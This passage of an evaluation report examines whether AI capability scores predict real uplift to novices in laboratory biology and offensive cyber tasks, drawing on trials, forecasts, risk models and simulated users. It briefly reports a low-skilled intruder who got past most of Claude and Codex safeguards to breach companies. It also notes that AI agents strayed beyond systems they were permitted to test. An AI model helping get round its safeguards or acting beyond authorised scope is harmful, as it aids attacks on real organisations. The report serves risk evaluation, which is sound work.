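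That estimate is optimistic. The 29 who found a workable plan despite bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench than the other 31. Counting only the last attempt could also inflate the 41%, because someone who started with the right fragments, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones would count as a planning failure. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be "as high as 41%".

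The recount also covers only the AI arm, so it can't show whether AI users chose worse fragments than people in the control arm, who searched the web. It shows where people failed, but not how much AI changed their chances. It also casts some doubt on the figure of 21 steps out of 22, because one of those steps, "requested the correct materials", was a loose measure of whether people knew what to do.

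### Newer models and the same mistakes

Rodriguez and colleagues compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026 and found that the newer ones no longer make several mistakes that had held participants back, including recommending the wrong fragments and the wrong assembly method. The older models also performed much worse with poorly written prompts. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift.

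A novice benefits both when a model gives better answers and when it handles vague or incomplete questions better. The second change lets a beginner use more of the model's ability, and a test that uses only expert-written questions would miss it.

Saved conversations from a human trial remain useful long after the trial ends, because testers can give the participants' own prompts to each new model and check its advice without recruiting anyone. However, a better first answer would change the rest of a real conversation, and the old log can't show what the person would have asked next or whether they would have followed the advice correctly. Reusing the prompts would still catch the kind of failure that ruined so many cloning attempts, which general biology scores missed.

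This is consistent with Anthropic's virus protocol trial, where the model's own score on the participants' task was close to the score of the people it helped. A model-only test seems to work best when it reproduces, under realistic conditions, a specific step that people must complete. Evaluators may only be able to identify those steps by watching where people fail.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

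In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating tacit knowledge as one thing. They wrote it for SecureBio, where Mak also worked on the reanalysis. They arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to follow a procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions or diagnose a failure that nobody has documented can take years.

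They think people who cite tacit knowledge as a barrier are often thinking of the last of these skills but apply the conclusion to all of them. They argue that expert judgement is hard to acquire but may not be necessary to do harm. As evidence that the basics are within reach, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students enter an international bioengineering competition each year.

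Those figures show that many people learn laboratory skills, but most of them presumably have teachers. The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had none. Its results give considerable support to Jia and colleagues' view at the easy end of the scale. So few participants passed the micropipetting test at first that the researchers had to relax the requirement for moving on, yet about four in five eventually met the full standard. More than half of the control arm managed cell culture. According to the trial's paper, people had expected this task to be difficult because the skills usually pass from mentor to student.

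Lack of manual skill is a more plausible barrier on the harder tasks. At least 59% of the participants with AI who had a workable cloning plan failed to make both plasmids. In each arm, only about a quarter of those who succeeded at cell culture also succeeded at virus production, though some may have run out of time because they had to finish one task before starting the other. The popularity of YouTube also suggests that participants needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

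The null result therefore doesn't show that tacit knowledge prevents novices from doing this work. Bad advice, hard manual work and a short timetable all contributed, and the trial was too small to separate their effects. Tacit knowledge probably explains a good part of the failures in cloning and virus production, but it can't explain why 31 people who requested materials for cloning ended up with a plan that could not have worked.

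Companies can expect the barrier created by bad advice to disappear as models improve, and the reanalysis suggests that some of it already has. Lack of manual skill would remain a barrier for longer, at least until better video guidance or laboratory robots reduced the need for that skill.

### When a robot does the work

*ABC-Bench* (2026), the benchmark that supplied the coding tasks in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, offers an early indication of what robots might change. A language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined DNA fragments into a plasmid. Sequencing confirmed that the experiment worked in all three runs.

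The model's first drafts contained errors, mostly wrong names for equipment and wrong commands for the robot's gripper. Each time the researchers showed it the error message, it fixed the problem in one attempt. It did better in the real laboratory than in simulation. The researchers suspect this is because the model didn't always check its own work in simulation, whereas in the laboratory they kept going until the instructions ran without errors. A person who only pasted in error messages would have got better results with this model than it scored alone.

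Three runs of one procedure is a small sample, and the robot handled only part of what the Active Site novices had to do, which included deciding what to make and from which pieces. Still, where a robot does the pipetting, execution depends much less on the user's manual skill, so the tier score should become a better guide to uplift.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a cloning procedure 79 times more efficient. The Active Site novices had the same model for their last two weeks, but the AI arm gained nothing in cloning. Helping a beginner succeed for the first time is a very different task from improving a procedure that already works.

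### A pilot at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos pilot is the only other wet-lab trial with detailed public results. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues then let those who had failed try again, and one more person in each group succeeded.

That makes four of five with AI and two of five without. The researchers report the figure without AI as three of five (60%), which doesn't match their counts. On either attempt, the gap in favour of AI was two people, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The direction agrees with the cell culture result at Active Site, but the pilot adds almost nothing to the estimate of the effect's size.

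Romero-Severson and colleagues give more valuable advice on design. They argue that researchers should divide a procedure into segments and let everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. The Active Site trial did this only in part. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so we can't tell from the results how well those who didn't would have done at virus production, or whether AI would have helped them.

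They also recommend a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete. The risk is that the task will be too hard for people with AI as well, as happened in the Active Site trial. In the control arm, 93% failed the core sequence, but nearly everyone with AI failed too, and nine successes were too few to learn much from. A useful task has to be one that people can complete only with AI, and researchers can't know in advance how hard to make it.

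The two teams disagree about statistics. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that novices differ too much in aptitude and motivation for formal significance tests to make sense, and that researchers should concentrate on describing how people succeed or fail. The history of the Active Site data supports the second point, because the most informative finding about cloning came from reading notebooks and conversations, nine months after the headline result. But random assignment and a large control arm showed that novices could learn cell culture without AI, which a detailed description of AI users alone would have missed.

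### What is still unpublished

AISI also studies how using AI affects people's success at laboratory tasks, but little of this work is public. In its December 2025 report, AISI said it aimed to release more of the results. It withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, which is reasonable, but outsiders need at least the success rate in each arm, the number of participants and some idea of how hard the tasks were to compare AISI's findings with Active Site's.

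No research group appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Developers have instead built model-only tests that look more like laboratory work. In the simulated workflow in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Turner describes, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results. In November 2026 OpenAI also introduced BioBasicsBench, 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing benchmarks, built on images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

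That should make BioBasicsBench a better guide to whether a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. But the benchmark still supplies the model with the data, whereas a novice first has to produce the data, notice that something looks odd and think to show it to the model. Two in five of the Active Site participants with AI never uploaded an image.

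## Trials and agent tests on cyber attack exercises

Cyber security is the field where tier scores are most likely to be able to stand in for uplift trials, because an AI agent can do much of the work itself. Two RAND studies allow a partial check because they used the same exercises, first with people who had chatbots and then with an AI agent.

### The trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted exercises on network operations, operating systems and software vulnerabilities. The exercises formed three attack chains of differing difficulty. RAND sorted the participants by skill, with novices at the bottom and "technical" participants above them. It gave a randomly chosen half of the participants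 access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most uplift estimates for whole chains were not statistically significant.

The trial was small for the questions it was meant to answer. If half of the participants were novices, each arm would have had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on the difference between the arms could be as large as 22 points, more than the 18-point gain. The margin on the comparison between novices and technical participants could reach 31 points, so the 13-point gap between them is only weak evidence that novices gain more.

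Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The figures exclude people who did not finish, so if AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, the novice figure understates the true gain in speed.

### Help at the first step

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every task.

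A gain at the first step can almost disappear by the end of a chain. Suppose 40% of novices pass the first step, and 30% of those remaining pass each of three later steps. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and changes nothing else, the share who finish doubles, but only from about 1% to 2%, a difference that a trial of this size couldn't detect.

AI may also have helped more on later steps than the pattern suggests. If participants had to pass one step to reach the next, AI would have helped weaker novices reach the second step. The participants with AI at that step would then have been less able, on average, than those without it, making AI look less useful there than it was.

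Aguirre and colleagues recommend that testers concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly produce more successful attacks. For a novice, the bottleneck may come at the start. Tasks that help a beginner get started belong in the lowest tiers, so a developer who watches only the expert tier would miss this bottleneck.

Safeguards also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those (about one in five people in the AI arm) needed three or more follow-ups. Solo scores measured with the safeguards off leave out this obstacle.

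### The same exercises with an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer and act on the results. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour. Participants in the trial had been given eight hours. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20.

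The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that novices could not in 2025.

These results differ strikingly from the trial's, but the models were newer and worked as agents instead of answering questions in a chat. The table shows which combinations RAND has reported.

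| | 2025 models | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with a chatbot | Almost nobody finished the harder chains | No result |
| Novices with an agent | No result | No result |
| Agent run by researchers | No result | Every challenge solved |

The most useful missing result for judging tier scores is how the 2025 models perform alone on the same chains. If the models had solved the harder chains, the trial would show that novices could not make use of that ability through a chat window. If the models had failed, the participants' poor results would mostly reflect the models' limits at the time, and a model-only test would have predicted those results correctly. The two RAND studies fit either explanation.

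In the follow-up, an AI model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. RAND presents this as a risk for real systems that their owners have only partly repaired. It also means that not every run started from scratch, so at least one of the follow-up's times and costs may be too low.

### What the tier scores of 2025 would have suggested

While the trial was running, AISI reported that the best models completed half of its apprentice tasks and had begun to complete expert ones. If those scores measured help to novices, a novice using such a model should have got at least some way into a difficult chain, but RAND found much less help than that.

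Other AISI results pointed to a more modest outcome. AISI tested models on a simulated network where they had to find nine hidden strings in sequence, and it published results for the first three. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three, but AISI says success rates remained low for the second and third. This roughly matches RAND's trial, where people got help at the start and rarely finished, though the networks and tasks were different. Still, a model-only test with sequential steps would have been a better guide to RAND's trial than the average over separate tasks.

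The same gap appeared in newer models. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks in spring 2026. AISI found that it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI estimates that the simulation would take a human expert about 14 hours. LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* gives AISI's figures for Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved all of RAND's challenges. The model completed 9.8 of the simulation's 32 steps on average, or 15.6 with extended time, and never more than 22. The chains that RAND's participants could not solve were therefore a good deal easier than breaking into a whole company network.

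The distinction already matters less than it did. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, performance kept rising with more computation. By May, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

### The same models, alone and as assistants

A student hacking competition comes closer to providing the missing comparison. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant that ran on three Claude models, including Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. They also ran the three models as agents, without human help, on the same 17 newly written challenges.

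The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours, while the competition lasted 24. The agent and the assistant used the same models here, so newer models can't explain why the agent did better than most people who had the assistant.

Tang and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the users. Their most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. Participants with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, while those with more experience succeeded in 62%. People new to AI received 91% of the safety refusals, a problem the agents did not have.

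Experience with AI could partly replace knowledge of security. Among participants who knew little about security but a lot about using AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. Of those who knew little about either, 85% solved one challenge or none. A tier label such as "apprentice" describes only security experience, so it can't distinguish between these two kinds of novice.

The model also had more than one solo score. The organisers had sorted the challenges into three tiers, and the table shows how many Sonnet 4.5 solved in each tier when run in four different agent programs.

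| Agent program | Easy (of 9) | Medium (of 6) | Hard (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| NYU agent | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The model's score on the easy tier ranged from 33% to 89%, depending on the program it was used with. A tester who had used only the weakest program would have concluded that the model was less capable than many of the students. Tang and colleagues found that the better programs let the model plan further ahead and use ordinary tools freely.

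The study is a limited test of the two designs. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to work without AI, so they could compare the agents with people but couldn't measure uplift. The agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the second-place result is the best of 12 combinations of model and program.

Opus 4.1, a 2025 model that RAND's participants could use, solved 8 of the 17 student challenges in Claude Code and 10 in the commercial agent. An agent built on it and working alone would probably have beaten many of the novices on the easiest chain, but it could easily have failed on the harder chains, because one unsolved step is enough to end the attempt. From this evidence, I think both changes mattered, but the size of each effect is unknown.

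### What an agent leaves for the person to do

In the earlier formula, h = s · e · x, the novice's success (h) depends on the solo score (s) and on how well the novice can elicit help (e) and carry it out (x). A chatbot user has to ask the right questions, run the commands and report the results. An agent does most of this itself, which moves e and x towards 1 and brings h closer to s.

The agent solved all of RAND's harder chains, so s is about 1. Almost nobody succeeded on them without AI, so p0 is about 0. The uplift, h · (1 − p0), is then roughly e · x, which here is the share of novices who can install the agent, give it the task and keep it running. If 30% of novices can do that, uplift is about 30 percentage points, and it rises to about 90 if 90% can.

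RAND's simple prompts suggest that a lack of security knowledge would not reduce this share much. But the researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could tell when a process had hung. A novice might think a hung process was still working, or give up on an attack that was about to succeed.

This is the best argument for using tier scores in cyber security, and suggests a cheaper way to estimate uplift. Researchers could measure p0 in one trial like RAND's and reuse it for each new agent, adding a small study of whether novices can operate the agent. They would have to repeat the control arm from time to time, because what people can find and do without AI also changes.

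The argument works only if the solo score measures the outcome that matters. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40 people with experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The researchers paired them by experience and randomly gave one of each pair Claude Code, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours on the same simulated network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

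| | Average score | Found weaknesses on internal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Testers without AI | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| Testers with AI | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone (one run) | 76 | No |

The agent alone scored slightly higher than the average tester who used it, so a model-only test would have been a good proxy when measured by score. But that test would have missed a gain of 50 percentage points in how far the attacker got into the network. The agent collected 22 valid findings on the outer systems and never got past them.

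A single run is weak evidence, though. Even if the agent alone could get inside 65% of the time, the same rate as the testers who used it, a single run would still fail 35% of the time. Yu and colleagues would need to repeat the run many times to show that people added something.

Their records show that all 20 testers with AI began by handing over the whole task, but they later intervened 1,131 times, or about seven times an hour each. More than half of these interventions came when the agent had stopped to wait for a reply. Some drew on expertise, such as moving the agent from an unproductive target to a better one. Others needed little more than persistence. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one tester asked it to keep looking, and the agent then got into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar message and stopped.

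A novice could also say "keep looking", but might not know where to point the agent. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes how the two companies gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten exercises based on serious real-world weaknesses. SC Media reports that the agents solved nine of the ten when the testers directed them to the right place. With a broader target and less direction, they could not solve the same nine, and each success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. A solo score from the directed version would overstate what the same agent could do for someone who didn't know where to start.

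### Who gains more

A study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, gives some support to RAND's hint that novices gain more. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues recruited 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person analysed two programs, one with AI help and one without, and wrote up how each program worked. With AI, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98% and matched the experts'. The experts gained almost nothing, and false statements by the AI sometimes misled them when they looked for vulnerabilities.

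These novices were not ordinary beginners, because the researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts and looked for people who had already used AI for reverse engineering. Participants also rated their own expertise. The AI was built into the analysis software, with ready-made functions such as summarising a piece of code, so users had less need to write good prompts than RAND's participants did. Understanding a program is also only one part of an attack.

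*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, examined the step from good code to a working result. Most of the ten models tested alone wrote complete, working code for eight simple exercises. Thirty-eight novices then made 101 attempts at the exercises. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 of a step further on average than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which combined the results exercise by exercise, also favoured the code, but the difference was not statistically significant.

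The models could write nearly all the code, but this help moved people forward by less than one step. The weaker participants gained most, closing 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain could be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually badly the first time tend to do better the next, with or without help.

In competition data, which teams gain most from AI depends on whether one counts challenges solved or work done per hour. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* compares teams that used AI with teams that did not. Overall, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.7, which suggests that weaker teams gain more. Yet the lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in loops, and the company reports that the best teams had the largest gains in output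 within a fixed time.

The advantage was also larger on medium challenges (3.89 times) than on hard ones (2.97 times), so it did not grow steadily with difficulty. But teams chose their own tools, and people who enter with a well-built agent may be more skilled or committed than those without one. Hack The Box sells cyber security training, and its article urges companies to train their staff to use AI.

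*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a university competition that was also affected by self-selection. Teams could guide a model themselves, let an agent work alone or combine the two. Agents and combined approaches completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use. The organisers gave bonus credit for autonomous approaches, which may have attracted more ambitious teams. This fits the idea that agents do best where a chatbot user would have to pass messages back and forth, but it doesn't show how the same team would have done with each approach.

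### Defenders, installation and access

All of these exercises used systems that nobody was defending. In AISI's 32-step simulation, the attacker also starts with access to the network. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests now need defenders who can notice an attack and respond, though such tests are harder to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI is adding active defences to its simulations.

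Defenders could again widen the gap between solo scores and real success. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 testers with AI strayed beyond the systems they had permission to test, 505 times in total. Only 2 of the 20 testers without AI did so, 8 times in total. On a monitored network, this would give defenders more chances to spot the intruder. An expert might know when to hold the agent back, but a novice probably wouldn't. Defenders can also use AI, and an exercise that tests only the attacker leaves that out.

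Installing the agent is a smaller obstacle. Sperisen and colleagues accept that it may daunt some non-technical users, but they expect it to get easier, partly because a chatbot can explain the steps.

Access may matter more. In October 2026, the *Cyber Weapon Index*, a ranking of models by the American consultancy Booz Allen, found that every leading US provider it tested restricts autonomous attacks. Some models refuse, and some companies screen requests or require special authorisation. Other models are less restrictive. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it could run authorised tests without frequent safety interruptions.

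Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes real attacks by an intruder who often gave the agents only vague instructions and got past most of their safeguards. The case shows that a person with little skill can succeed against real companies, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate because nobody has counted the novices who tried the same thing and failed.

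## Forecasts and simulated users as a bridge from scores to people

A developer that has a tier score but no trial can try to estimate uplift from the score. It can ask experts for a forecast, build a risk model from many smaller expert estimates, or have a second AI play the novice and measure how well the pair does. These methods don't require a new trial, but each relies on assumptions about how people behave. Researchers have compared some of those assumptions with how real people behave.

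### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

In the Active Site trial, novices with AI were no more likely than the control arm to finish the core laboratory tasks. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a track record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts for finishing all three core tasks.

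| | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The median forecast for the AI arm was about five times too high. Chance can't explain an error that large, because 4 successes among 77 people make a true success rate above about 13% implausible. The 12% forecast for the control arm was close enough to the result that chance could explain the difference. Most forecasters therefore had a reasonable idea of how hard the work was but expected too much from AI.

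The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. They expected AI to raise that number by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The superforecasters were closest on the success rates and the virologists were closest on the risk ratio, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists' error still matters for tier scores, because testers who ask specialists to label tasks rely on the same kind of judgement about what novices can do.

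After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters forecast again. Their median forecast for the AI arm in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was 7%, and half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range looks too narrow, because the first trial's margin of error ran from about 1% to 13% and the forecasters did not yet know that many cloning failures came from bad advice that newer models no longer give.

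Parry and colleagues also asked how a larger effect would change the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of that risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory thus corresponded to roughly a doubling of the risk, but no trial can check how laboratory gains translate into outbreak risk.

### How a risk model turns a score into harm

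A forecast of a whole trial gives one number and little sign of where it went wrong. Risk models ask for many smaller estimates instead. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They worked in six steps:

1. They described each attack by the type of attacker, the type of target and the general method.
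2. They calculated expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. They split the chance of success into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK.
4. They estimated every quantity for a world without useful AI, from crime statistics and case studies.
5. They asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones.
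6. They drew values at random from the experts' ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to get a range for the total (a method called Monte Carlo simulation).

With B for the benchmark result and s₁, s₂ and so on for success at each stage, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success | B) = P(s₁ | B) · P(s₂ | s₁, B) · P(s₃ | s₂, B) · …

Suppose an attack has three stages and each succeeds half the time, so 12.5% of attempts work. If experts think an AI with a certain score would raise each stage's success rate to 60%, then 21.6% of attempts would work. If they also think it would double the number of attackers, expected harm rises to about 3.5 times its original level.

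Errors in the estimates also multiply. In the one scenario that human experts worked through, a ransomware attack on small businesses, they had to estimate ten quantities. If each estimate were 20% too high, the final estimate would be about six times too high.

The work is also demanding. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. Each gave 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

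Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. Their estimates of the chance of success at each stage differed by 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve the easier ones. Human experts made mistakes too, and one gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty.

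This comparison tests whether an AI can reproduce expert opinion, but not whether that opinion matches what attackers can do with AI, which is what matters for uplift. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no data connect benchmark scores to changes in these quantities, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. The laboratory trial tested a similar kind of judgement in biology and found that most of the experts' predictions were too high.

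The choice of benchmark is another problem. Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tasks, neither of which tests persuasion, but persuasion is central to the phishing scenario, which showed the largest uplift from the 2025 models.

Risk models can still cover cases that no trial could, such as AI models that do not exist yet or attacks by states. Building one also requires experts to commit to an estimate for each stage. A trial like RAND's could check some of those estimates directly if the experts wrote them down beforehand for the same exercises.

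### Simulated patients and real ones

A simulated user replaces the novice rather than the expert. One model receives a task and a description of the person it should play, then asks another model for help. Medicine is a good field for testing this method because researchers can compare simulated users with real ones without helping anyone do something dangerous.

Bean, Payne and colleagues made that comparison in the medical trial mentioned earlier, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three randomly assigned groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally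 would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

The researchers then had models play the patients, with ten conversations for each combination of scenario and assistant.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulation closed a little over half of the gap between the models' solo score and real people's results on naming conditions, but none of the gap on choosing what to do.

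The error in an uplift estimate is worse than the table suggests, because using simulated patients would have reversed the estimate's sign. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users, which implies that about 47% of the control group succeeded. A researcher who compared simulated patients with this control group would have concluded that AI raised the success rate by about 14 points. In the trial, people with AI did about 13 points worse than the control group.

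The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating real people's scores to simulated patients' scores, where a slope of 1 would mean that real people scored 10 points higher when simulated patients scored 10 points higher. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action, depending on the assistant, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one, while real people's answers varied.

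One likely reason is that real people left things out. In 16 of the 30 real conversations the researchers read, the user began with incomplete information, and in only 7 of those did the user add to it later. A simulated user has the whole scenario in its instructions and probably passes on more of it. Real users also chose badly among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those on people's final lists.

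Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and didn't train the simulated patients on real conversations, so a newer simulator, or one trained on such conversations, might have done better.

### Training a simulator on real conversations

Chang and colleagues trained a user simulator in *ChatBench*, the study that compared models alone, people alone and people using models on the same questions. The simulator, built on GPT-4o, received a question and wrote the user's first message. After each reply, it either sent another message or chose an answer. They trained it on real users' conversations about 237 questions and tested it on 159 others. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy correlated with real users' accuracy across questions.

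| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator predicted people's performance less well than the model's solo score did. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training reduced its average error from 19 to 15 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 23 to 17 for the smaller model. But for the smaller model, the trained simulator's correlation was only slightly better than the solo score's.

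Chang and colleagues also fitted a much simpler formula that used only people's accuracy without AI and the model's accuracy alone. Its predictions had correlations of 0.55 and 0.63 in the study's two versions of the task, close to the simulator's. The comparison is rough because they didn't test the formula on the same held-out questions, but it suggests that a control arm and the model's solo score might together be nearly as informative as a simulator trained on thousands of conversations.

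The test questions were new to the simulator, but almost everything else was the same as in training, including the subjects, the chat interface, the two assistants and the pool of participants. The simulator also predicted accuracy with AI rather than uplift. The study therefore doesn't show that a simulator trained on school mathematics could predict how novices would manage a virology protocol.

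To train a simulated user for biology, researchers would need conversations with real novices, which usually means running the AI arm of a trial first. The laboratory trial produced tens of thousands of prompts from novices. Testers have already tried some of them on newer models, and could also use them to train a simulator.

### Why models play novices badly

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better models won't solve the problem on their own. The study compared 31 simulators with 451 real people who took the place of simulated customers in a test of customer-service agents. On a 100-point scale of similarity to real users, different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at once and seldom objected to mistakes,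 which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. GPT-5 was slightly less realistic than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the four models trained specially to imitate people did worse than both.

Simulators did better at predicting whether a task would succeed. The closest one's success rates differed from real people's by about 10 points on average, while groups of real people differed from each other by about 8. A simulator that doesn't talk like a person can therefore still give a fair estimate of the success rate, at least when the task is changing a flight or returning an order.

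Simulated users can also make an AI look less helpful than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used retail tasks from the same test. On tasks the agent had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded with real American customers 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five attempts, it succeeded with real customers 39% of the time. Part of these gaps is regression to the mean, because the researchers sorted the tasks by those same five attempts. Underestimating the agent is the more dangerous error in safety testing, where a developer might use a low simulated score to rule out uplift.

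The choice of simulator also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate moved from 67% to 76%, a shift big enough to hide or create a modest uplift. Simulated customers also matched speakers of Standard American English (average error of about 12 points) better than speakers of African American Vernacular English (about 20 points).

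Novices are especially hard to simulate because the model has to act as if it knows less than it does, a problem education researchers call the "competence paradox". *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes specifying exactly what a simulated student knows and gets wrong, but keeping a model within those limits is difficult. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models playing beginners reasoned more coherently and at greater length than real learners, and giving them more context made this worse. *StudentSim* (2026) cites evidence that simulated students also differ from real ones in how often they solve problems and what kinds of errors they make.

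In the cloning task, many real novices followed bad advice about which DNA fragments to use. A simulated novice that already knew the right fragments might correct the advice or ask a better question, so the simulation wouldn't reproduce the failure that stopped so many people. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model forget what a novice wouldn't know. That might help with missing knowledge, but a simulated novice still can't do bench work. In the earlier formula, it could help estimate how much advice a person elicits (e), but not how well they carry it out (x).

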